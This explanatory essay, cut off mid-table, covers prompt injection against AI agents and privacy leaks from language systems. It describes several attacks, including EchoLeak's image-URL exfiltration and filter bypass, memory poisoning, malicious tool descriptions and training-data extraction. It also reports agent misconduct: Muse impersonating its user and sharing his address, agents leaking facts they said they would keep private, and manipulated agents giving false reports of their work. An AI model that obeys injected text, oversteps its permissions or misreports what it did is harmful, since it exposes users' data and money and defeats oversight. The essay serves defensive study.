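Documents can carry instructions that the people reading them don't notice. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research preprints with hidden instructions, in white or very small type, telling AI systems to review the papers favorably. One author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI. Whatever the motive, hiding the text was indirect prompt injection, and it required no technical skill.

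Tool descriptions are a less obvious place to hide an attack. The harness has to put a short description of each tool into the input so the model can choose among them. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The tool's maker writes the description, and the model uses it as guidance on how to work, which may give it more influence than a stranger's email. In 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated that a malicious description can change how an agent uses its *other* tools. For example, a trivia service's description could cause an agent to leak messages from a connected messaging account. The user might see only the tool's name, and the maker can change the description after the user has approved the tool.

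An attack on a system's stored memory can cause harm in conversations long after the one in which it was planted. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could get ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent him copies of the user's conversations, including new ones unrelated to the page. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out. The attack is hard to investigate because the user has no reason to connect the harm with the page.

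### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and made public in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email, files and chats they can open.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. Its instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, so Microsoft's injection filter did not flag them. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot's search returned the email along with internal material, because the attacker had written the email to match topics an employee was likely to ask about. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from its input into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and its request sent the information out.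 Microsoft had safeguards against outside links and images, but the researchers found a link format that one safeguard missed and a trusted Microsoft service that would forward the request.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, which is true only of the email. The employee did not have to open or click it, but did have to ask Copilot something. Security training would not have helped, because asking Copilot questions is the normal way to use it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

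EchoLeak met all three conditions of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Any agent that meets all three can leak data through a single injected prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Copilot could send data out by displaying an image, so it didn't need permission to send email.

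Meta turned the idea into a rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent that works without human approval to have at most two of the three properties. Meta's version of the third property also covers actions that change something. This matters for the baker because a fraudster who wants her money doesn't need to get any data out, and needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments.

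### Attacks in real use

Aim Security's researchers built EchoLeak as a demonstration. Evidence that criminals were attacking agents became much stronger in 2026. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition of a report by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software weaknesses, listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition could cite known flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

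In February 2026, an autonomous attack bot called hackerbot-claw began exploiting badly configured automation in open-source projects. In March, it stole the credential for publishing LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models, and released two versions with a backdoor. People downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before the backdoor was removed. In another case, the maker of postmark-mcp, a tool for the Model Context Protocol, published fifteen clean versions and then added one line of code that sent data out.

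These are serious attacks on things that agents trust, but in Help Net Security's account, neither depended on a model mistaking data for an instruction. The bot stole a credential, and the postmark-mcp line was ordinary malicious code. The headline's claim that prompt injection drives most failures seems to rest on the fact that OWASP linked it to six of its ten risk categories, which doesn't measure how many incidents it caused. Many of the other entries are flaws that researchers disclosed, with no known victim. One flaw in Cursor, a coding agent, let an attacker tamper with the agent's working environment so that harmless commands did something else. Cursor's list of pre-approved commands made the attack easier, because the agent ran them without asking.

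Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, which suggests that some companies have traced real losses to it. The estimate doesn't include how often such breaches happen. Public reports probably undercount these attacks, since victims can't report an attack if they never notice that an agent is following someone else's instructions.

### What the newest tests measured

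Developers now publish attack success rates when they release a model, usually in a safety report called a system card. The numbers are hard to compare because some are the share of single attempts that worked, while others are the share of test situations in which at least one of several attempts worked.

OpenAI published test results for GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026. The model withstood 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross. Against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, it withstood 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August figures for the three previous-generation models and notes that they describe results in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

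A widely used outside test of Claude models comes from Gray Swan, a security company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. VentureBeat covers an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where Gray Swan's automated attacker adapted its attacks to the model.

| Model | Setting | How the test counts | Attack success rate |
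|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, October 2026 | Share of attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests, August 2026 | Share of attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | Share of attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | Share of attacks | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Success within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
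| Claude Fable 5 | Same | Success within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Single attempts | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same, with extra safeguards | Single attempts | 2.09% |

The table's figures for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are similar but not comparable, because OpenAI counted individual attacks while Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt. The attacks also differ, so a ratio between the two models' success rates would mean little.

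The risk of an attack succeeding depends on the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.8 in a web browser, attackers hijacked the agent about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons, download files and take many other actions, and that an attacker with some influence over the agent can exploit any of them.

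Opus 5 did far better in the browser. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 3.7% without safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them. One safeguard scans content for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and another blocks dangerous actions before they happen, so an attacker has to beat both. The fall from 31% to 3.7% may exaggerate the progress. The 3.7% is probably a share of attempts, since it does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 129, while the 31% may be a share of scenarios. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

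Larger or more expensive models aren't always more resistant to these attacks. Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.93%, beat the more powerful Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than the larger Claude models on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen.

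Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows the model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. The card also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

People can devise attacks that a fixed test set does not include. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants had to hijack an AI agent and keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

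### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

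Some published success rates don't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Anthropic once gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, but reported the percentage of all attacks that succeeded. Suppose there were 100 environments and the result was 1%. The attacker might have succeeded 100 times in one environment and never in the others, or once in every environment. A user would much prefer the first result, but the average is the same for both.

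The formula can also mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for one model at three numbers of attempts, so the formula can be checked against them.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent | If 37% of situations never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

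Assuming that attempts are independent predicts the measurements tolerably for 10 attempts and badly for 100. The last column assumes instead that the model never fails in 37% of the test situations, and that each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The measurements at 1 and 100 attempts determine those two numbers, which then predict the measurement at 10 to within half a percentage point. The real situations surely don't divide so neatly, and the model might fail on the thousandth attempt in some where it withstood 100. Still, the fit suggests that the independence formula overshoots because an attacker's failures are partly evidence that the situation is hard to attack, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

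Independence can fail in the other direction when attackers learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. Outcomes can also be linked across victims. If a fraudster sends one message to 100 bakeries that use the same agent, wording that works on one copy of the model will often work on the others. The average number of thefts may be the same as with independent attempts, but the thefts are more likely to happen all at once.

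### Is the problem permanent?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) try to show why in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*.

They reject the usual description of the problem as instructions hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious command, only a claim that could be false. An agent can't handle refunds if it ignores all such claims, but if it believes them all, an attacker can use false ones to steal money.

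The paper analyzes such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is proper. A norm specifies who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it may pass. The paper extends the theory from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker succeeds by falsifying one of these five details, such as by forging a sender or inventing a permission, so that an improper action appears proper.

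Their proof compares two cases. In one, the plumber has changed banks and emails the baker his new account number. In the other, a fraudster sends the same email. The agent can't check anything that would distinguish the two cases, so it must pay with the same probability, *q*, in both. It sends the baker's money to the fraudster with probability *q* in the second case and wrongly refuses the plumber with probability 1 − *q* in the first. These two error rates add up to 1, whatever value of *q* training produces.

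This is correct, and it applies equally to people. The baker couldn't tell the two emails apart either, but she could phone the plumber, and then the two worlds would no longer look the same to her. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish that such a pair of worlds will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently, but they don't prove this.

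The theorem also doesn't measure how severe the trade-off is. Suppose the invoice is for $800 and a needless delay costs the baker $10. Paying on the basis of the email makes sense only if fewer than about one in eighty such emails is fraudulent. An agent that always held the payment would inconvenience a few honest plumbers and stop every thief who used this trick. The trade-off is worse where delay does more harm or where unverifiable claims arrive constantly.

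The paper's experiments are more worrying than its theorem. The researchers built an email assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it only to summarize messages. An attacking model then wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply the user had not authorized. Ordinary emails with a claim of authority worked 0.67% of the time. The attacking model, which revised its emails after each failure, succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It had three independent runs of up to 15 rounds in each scenario, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

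These attackers had considerable help, because they knew the operator's instructions and got feedback from a judging model on which part of the deception had worked. To succeed, they also only had to make the agent send an email, which didn't need to contain anything secret. Most importantly, their most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. A system can tell the two worlds apart in that case by checking the user's sent mail. The result exposes a bad weakness in a model that works alone, but not the unavoidable weakness in the proof.

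Filters did no better. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails, each pair differing in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant was already authorized to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A poor result was almost inevitable, because the detectors were given only the email and the right answer depended on what the user had allowed. But many real filters also examine content without that information.

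Training a model to resist prompt injection can even make it less safe. A Llama model sent an unauthorized reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version with this training did so for 88.2%. Both versions refused to act on 4,300 injections from an earlier public challenge. The user had asked for warnings, but the specially trained version gave them for only 54.6% of these injections, compared with 89.8% for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore familiar attacks without reporting them.

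The case for training is that attack success rates are falling. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's rate for indirect attacks on its Sol models fell by about a quarter between August and October 2026, if the tests stayed the same. The company had trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding attacks that work, so developers no longer have to wait for outsiders to invent them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own tests give some support to this view. In one, a colleague's email combined a request that the agent was allowed to carry out with one that it wasn't. GPT-5.2 did what it wasn't allowed to do in 65% of scenarios, and the later GPT-5.4 did so in 34%. The newest models in the paper are also older than those in the table of current rates.

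However, defenses with low reported attack success rates have failed under stronger tests before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to them. The original reports put attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers' newer tests include adaptive attackers, which makes them more credible than those early reports. But an attacker who tries many versions of a hidden command may not be good at inventing a plausible department head.

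Training will probably keep reducing the errors a model makes when it has the evidence to avoid them, such as obeying a command in a newsletter or trusting a quotation that the sent mail contradicts. Most attacks today seem to exploit such errors, so further training could prevent many more of them. But training cannot supply evidence that the agent doesn't have. In those cases, the error rate depends on what the system can check, what it may do without checking, and what its user has made clear. In the test with the combined requests, violations fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2, when the researchers added a statement from the user that messages to outsiders needed sign-off.

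## How private information gets out

EchoLeak required an attacker, a planted email and a gap in Microsoft's safeguards. Language systems also leak private information when nobody has hijacked them, often through ordinary use by honest people.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversharing | A whole document, when a few lines would do | A copy that the operator now holds | The user; an employer that supplies a suitable tool; the operator, by flagging sensitive details |
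| Accidental publication | A chat that the user thinks is private | A public page | The operator, which chose the labels and defaults |
| Sharing in the wrong setting | Mail, files or an address that an agent uses for its work | A true fact, sent to the wrong person or at the wrong time | The operator, and sometimes the user |
| Repeated training data | Text about people, from the web or from old chats | The same text, in an answer to a stranger | The developer |

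### Typing in more than the task needs

Suppose the baker wants help writing to an employee who keeps missing shifts. The chatbot needs only the dates and the tone she wants, but she pastes in the whole email thread because it's quicker, and in that thread the employee explains his diagnosis. The operator now has medical information about someone who never used its product. Deleting the chat may not delete the operator's copy. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, and the order stood until September.

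This kind of oversharing is common in routine tasks. In *Trust No Bot*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found personally identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests from real chatbot conversations. The users had agreed to let their chats be released in exchange for free access, so they may not be typical.

Professionals who handle confidential information seem more careful. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals from eight fields, including law and healthcare. Many worried that a model might absorb what they typed and later reveal it. They devised their own precautions, such as deleting real names, distorting some facts and keeping their requests vague. They also treated every answer as an unverified draft, and one analyst complained that this only added to the "auditing" workload.

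The professionals interviewed described what they do, but nobody measured whether it works. Deleting names may not be enough. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to infer attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it could still infer many attributes after a commercial tool had removed the explicit identifiers. A lawyer who deletes a client's name but leaves the town, the trade and the date of the accident has left details that could identify the client.

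Software could look for sensitive details before the user presses send. Researchers have paid this idea little attention. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviewed 60 studies of how users can control language models and classed only four as mainly about privacy. One tool in the review, a detector by Yao Dou and colleagues (2024), looks for 19 kinds of self-disclosure. It scored just over 65% on a measure that combines the share of disclosures it finds with the share of its flags that are right. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about a third of disclosures, and about a third of its flags would be wrong. Another tool, the browser extension Rescriber, helped people remove unnecessary details from their messages, but the study had only 12 participants.

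Limited evidence suggests that detection helps. Belosevic objects that such tools take time and attention, and that they may shift responsibility to users without fixing how the system handles their data. Users would probably ignore a warning that appeared on every third message, as they do other frequent warnings.

Employers can help by approving a tool whose operator has agreed not to train on the company's data. A corporate lawyer told Hu and colleagues that the company had no formal policy, which left its staff in a "gray area". Some employers have tried bans instead. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. But under a ban, employees still have the work they wanted a chatbot's help with, and they can use one through a personal account.

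The best evidence for approved tools comes from Netskope, a company that monitors network traffic for employers. In January 2026 it reported that 47% of people who used generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. These changes are consistent with good approved tools drawing people away from personal accounts, but Netskope did not test the cause and sells products for the problem it measured. It also found that incidents of staff sending sensitive data to AI services had doubled. An approved account changes who holds the data, but the baker's employee might still object to the data being pasted in.

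### Chats that became public pages

ChatGPT users can share a chat by creating a link to a copy of it. In 2025 OpenAI briefly added a checkbox at this step, labeled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller, paler type that the chat could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that a Google search turned up nearly 4,500 shared chats, some of them about addiction, abuse or mental health. The pages did not show users' names, but some people had typed enough personal details to identify themselves.

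OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". The company worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results. But 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the chats, and neither OpenAI nor Google could take back those copies.

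The checkbox was empty by default, but that did not prevent this. The label was the weak point, because a woman sending a chat to her sister could reasonably think "discoverable" meant her sister could open it. "Let anyone find this chat on Google" would have been harder to misread. xAI's Grok had a worse default, because its share button created a page that search engines could list, without offering a separate choice. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Nobody outside the companies knows how many chats people shared on each service, so we can't tell from the counts how much the checkbox helped.

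Meta's version is a harder case for designers because it showed users a preview before they published. The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. After a chat, a user could press a share button, preview the post and publish it. By June, reporters were finding medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses in the feed. Some posts were easy to trace because people had signed in with a public Instagram account. Meta replied that chats were private unless users went through several steps to share them. That was true, but it seems unlikely that people who posted about their rashes understood that those steps would make their chats public.

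The preview showed people what they had just typed, but they needed to know who would see it. Meta later added a warning that posts were visible to everyone, but gave no figures on whether accidental posts declined.

Some evidence for previewing a post's audience comes from an older product, Facebook. In *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook*, Yang Wang and colleagues (2014) altered the site for 28 people over six weeks. One change showed the profile pictures of five people, picked at random from everyone who would be able to see the post. The researchers concluded that such reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. Another change delayed each post for a few seconds, which some participants found useful and others annoying. The trial was small, and a public feed has no friends' faces to show, but a chatbot could at least display the finished page as a stranger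 would see it.

### Muse and the keyboard

An agent that writes and sends messages itself can disclose information without anyone choosing to share it. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let the agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He had listed a Logitech keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between eight and ten that evening.

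In *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) reported from Robb's screenshots that the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account. Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent the buyer an apology and then told Robb what had happened.

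David Singleton, of the Muse team, responded that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse had followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb said that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. Both were partly right. When Robb went through the records with Meta, he found that he had allowed Muse to message Marketplace buyers, according to Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse had asked whether to allow this once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". Its replies followed a template containing the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself.

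Meta said that its review found no breach of the privacy rules in force. Robb told the Associated Press that he had expected the agent to check with him anyway before it shared his address or accepted an offer (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He had some reason to expect this, since Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. "Allow Always" gave Muse permission to send messages, but nobody had asked Robb whether he wanted to sell to this buyer, at this price, from his home that night.

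The address was hardly a secret, since Marketplace sellers routinely give theirs to strangers. Contextual integrity helps locate what went wrong by comparing each part of an information flow with the norms of the setting. The parts are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the conditions of sharing. A change in any of these can turn harmless sharing of a fact into a violation.

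| Part | In Robb's case | What a seller would normally expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Muse, writing as Robb | The seller, or a helper who admits to being one |
| Recipient | A stranger who had made an offer | A buyer whose offer the seller has accepted |
| Subject | Robb | The seller |
| Type of information | Home address | Pickup address |
| Conditions | A standing permission to send messages | The seller has agreed to this sale and will be there |

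The most serious mismatch is in the conditions. A filter that looked for addresses in outgoing messages could not have detected it, because an approved sale could produce the same message. Muse would have needed to withhold the address until Robb accepted the offer. Robb proposed labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". That would fix the sender row and might have saved the buyer some waiting, but the buyer would still have had the address.

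Robb told Muse never again to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and it replied that it would comply. Such an instruction is weak protection. Robb had set a minimum price for another item, and Muse had still suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less, an error Meta acknowledged. Ordinary software that withheld the address would work whether or not the model followed the instruction.

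The case ended well enough. The buyer came back and bought something else, though Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### Whether the user would notice

Robb would presumably have refused a pickup he didn't know about and couldn't attend, but a private detail in the middle of a well-written email is easier to miss.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested 300 people in the United States, 50 in each of six scenarios. In one scenario, a friend asks for help with a job opportunity, and the available messages describe another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants first wrote their own reply, then read an agent's reply and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had chosen agent replies that disclosed every sensitive detail, and they did not mention privacy until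 after this choice. Participants then rated how harmful each disclosure would be, which let the researchers judge leaks by each person's own standards.

On average, the participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The figure rose to 38.4% when the researchers replaced the draft with the agent's reply for everyone who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also did so for people who thought both were good. The 55.0% may leave out people who rated nothing as harmful, though the increase is large either way. An average over all 300 participants could not exceed 50%, because the paper's breakdown shows that at least 151 of them either rated nothing as harmful or chose a reply without any harmful detail.

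Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason, although 63.7% had said they would want to review such a reply before it was sent. Another 64 people, about a fifth of the sample, disclosed little in their own drafts but then accepted the agent's. More than half of them praised its extra detail, which in these scenarios included the leaked information. These people cared about privacy and recognized the harm when the researchers asked about it, but nothing on the screen had reminded them to consider it.

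The survey may overestimate or underestimate how often people miss leaks in real use. People may read more carefully when a message will go to their actual boss. But the participants had just written their own version and could compare it with the agent's, which most users will not be able to do. The harm ratings may also be inflated, because participants gave them right after being told who would receive each detail and whom it concerned. The models, including GPT-3.5, were old even for 2024, so current agents may produce fewer leaks.

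User review also protects other people less than it protects the user. Participants tended to see less harm in disclosing someone else's information on social media than in disclosing their own. One participant, playing a therapist, wrote a Facebook post that included the patient's name and everything else about the case.

Zhang and colleagues suggest reminding users of the parts of contextual integrity when they review a message. A reminder might read, "This tells your friend about another candidate's trauma." After participants saw details presented in roughly this way, the share who raised privacy concerns rose from 15.3% to 36.7%. But they couldn't choose a reply again, so the study doesn't show whether the reminder would have stopped any leaks.

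An agent can leak private information through its actions without stating it in a message. *AgentTell* (2026) describes tests in which browser agents learned a private fact and then continued their task at a new site. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned. It revealed the fact anyway in 784 of those sessions, or 56.7%. In one, Claude noted that it was continuing without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the help guide for the Plus plan, so anyone who could see that click could infer the plan. In a similar session, Gemini recognized the problem and chose the general help page.

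An agent can't reveal information it doesn't have, so data minimization gives a system only the information its current task needs. Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *AirGapAgent*, which uses two models. One reads the user's task and selects the necessary data, and the other receives only that data and talks to outsiders. When an outsider invented a context to justify asking for more, an ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra protected 45% of the user's private data, while the two-model design protected 97%. The test used deliberate deception and simulated users, so it is only indirect evidence about accidental leaks. The design also would not have helped Robb much, because a pickup requires an address. Minimization would have to apply to each step of the sale, with the agent receiving the address last.

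Withdrawing an agent's access later does little to protect information it has already seen. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warned that an agent with access to a credit card account can read its whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets users stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received.

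### Repeated training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts its training text well. This can go so far that the model can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times. People mentioned in those passages may never have used a language system. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose online data is used for training have not consented and don't know about it.

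Language models can memorize private information in their training text and reproduce it. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, used statistical tests to select 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were. Sixteen contained the contact details of private individuals. The yield was low, but GPT-2 was a small model trained on public web pages. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a strange, repetitive request made ChatGPT drop its usual conversational style and print training text. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal details. OpenAI blocked the request, but this did not remove the text from the model.

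Later models still memorize training data. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, recovered about 96% of a Harry Potter novel from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, a famous novel appears in training data far more often than anyone's home address, so this result is a poor measure of the risk to a private person.

Chats can also become training data, which the professionals in the interviews feared. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train on their chats, with the switch in the pop-up already set to "on". Such presets strongly affect what people agree to. In an experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues (2002), about 48% of people agreed to further contact about health surveys when they had to tick a box to accept, and about 96% when they had to tick one to refuse. A private default is therefore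 much better supported by evidence than most of the remedies for oversharing, and it takes no effort from the user.

Developers can also reduce memorization directly by removing duplicates from the training data, which is easy and effective. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, a model generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often.

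Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one passage can affect the trained model, usually by capping each passage's influence during training and adding random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one passage, *M* the training procedure, and *S* any set of possible resulting models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

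A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, so training on a given passage can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely as it would be without that passage. Google found no detectable memorization in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to single passages of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose address appears on fifty web pages gets much weaker protection.

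## When a manipulated system misleads its user

Muse was late to tell Matt Robb that a buyer had waited outside his building, but it did tell him. An agent that an attacker has manipulated may give its user a false account of its work or leave out the harmful part. A user who thinks everything went well has no reason to call the bank or change a password.

### From a planted text to a false answer

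The attacker first corrupts something the agent relies on, often by indirect prompt injection. The agent then presents the corrupted result to its user as ordinary work. Suppose the fraudulent newsletter has led the baker's agent to pay the wrong account. The agent reports that it has paid the plumber's invoice, and the baker reads no other message about the payment. Nothing in the model's input contradicts the report, so it is as fluent and confident as a true one.

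In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this agent-mediated deception. They group the attacks by what users take for granted: that an agent reads genuine information (the perception boundary), that its memory is accurate (the memory boundary), and that its tools work faithfully (the action boundary).

In phishing, a stranger sends a message to trick someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. People have had years of advice to distrust such messages. With an agent, the user chose the assistant and started the task, so their question changes, as Li and colleagues put it, from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" Advice to check the sender doesn't help when the sender is the user's own agent. Some phishing exploits the same kind of trust, as when a fraudster takes over a colleague's mailbox.

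A manipulated agent can mislead its user without saying anything false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, a manipulated hiring agent could describe two candidates accurately but leave out the better one's main achievement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges clearly showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Many also followed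 the aid's wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted them. An attacker who manipulates an agent can benefit from both errors, because the user may overlook an action the agent didn't report and accept a recommendation that the documents don't support.

Checking less is often sensible. If the baker's agent gets 999 payments in 1,000 right and each takes two minutes to check, she would spend about 33 hours checking for each error she caught. But that record comes from honest invoices, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle a fraudulent one.

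An agent's manner can add to the user's trust, and a language model can easily sound confident and warm whether or not its answer is good. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, found that warm answers led users to agree more. Consulting other sources counteracted over-reliance, even without long conversations with the chatbot. If the agent has been manipulated, though, the user would have to open those sources, because an attacker can make the agent invent citations.

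### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice such attacks. They built a platform with realistic materials, including a working email client and a code library, and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks had worked against it in 98.9% of trial runs. Each participant did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack.

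| Task | Boundary | What the attack made the agent do | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
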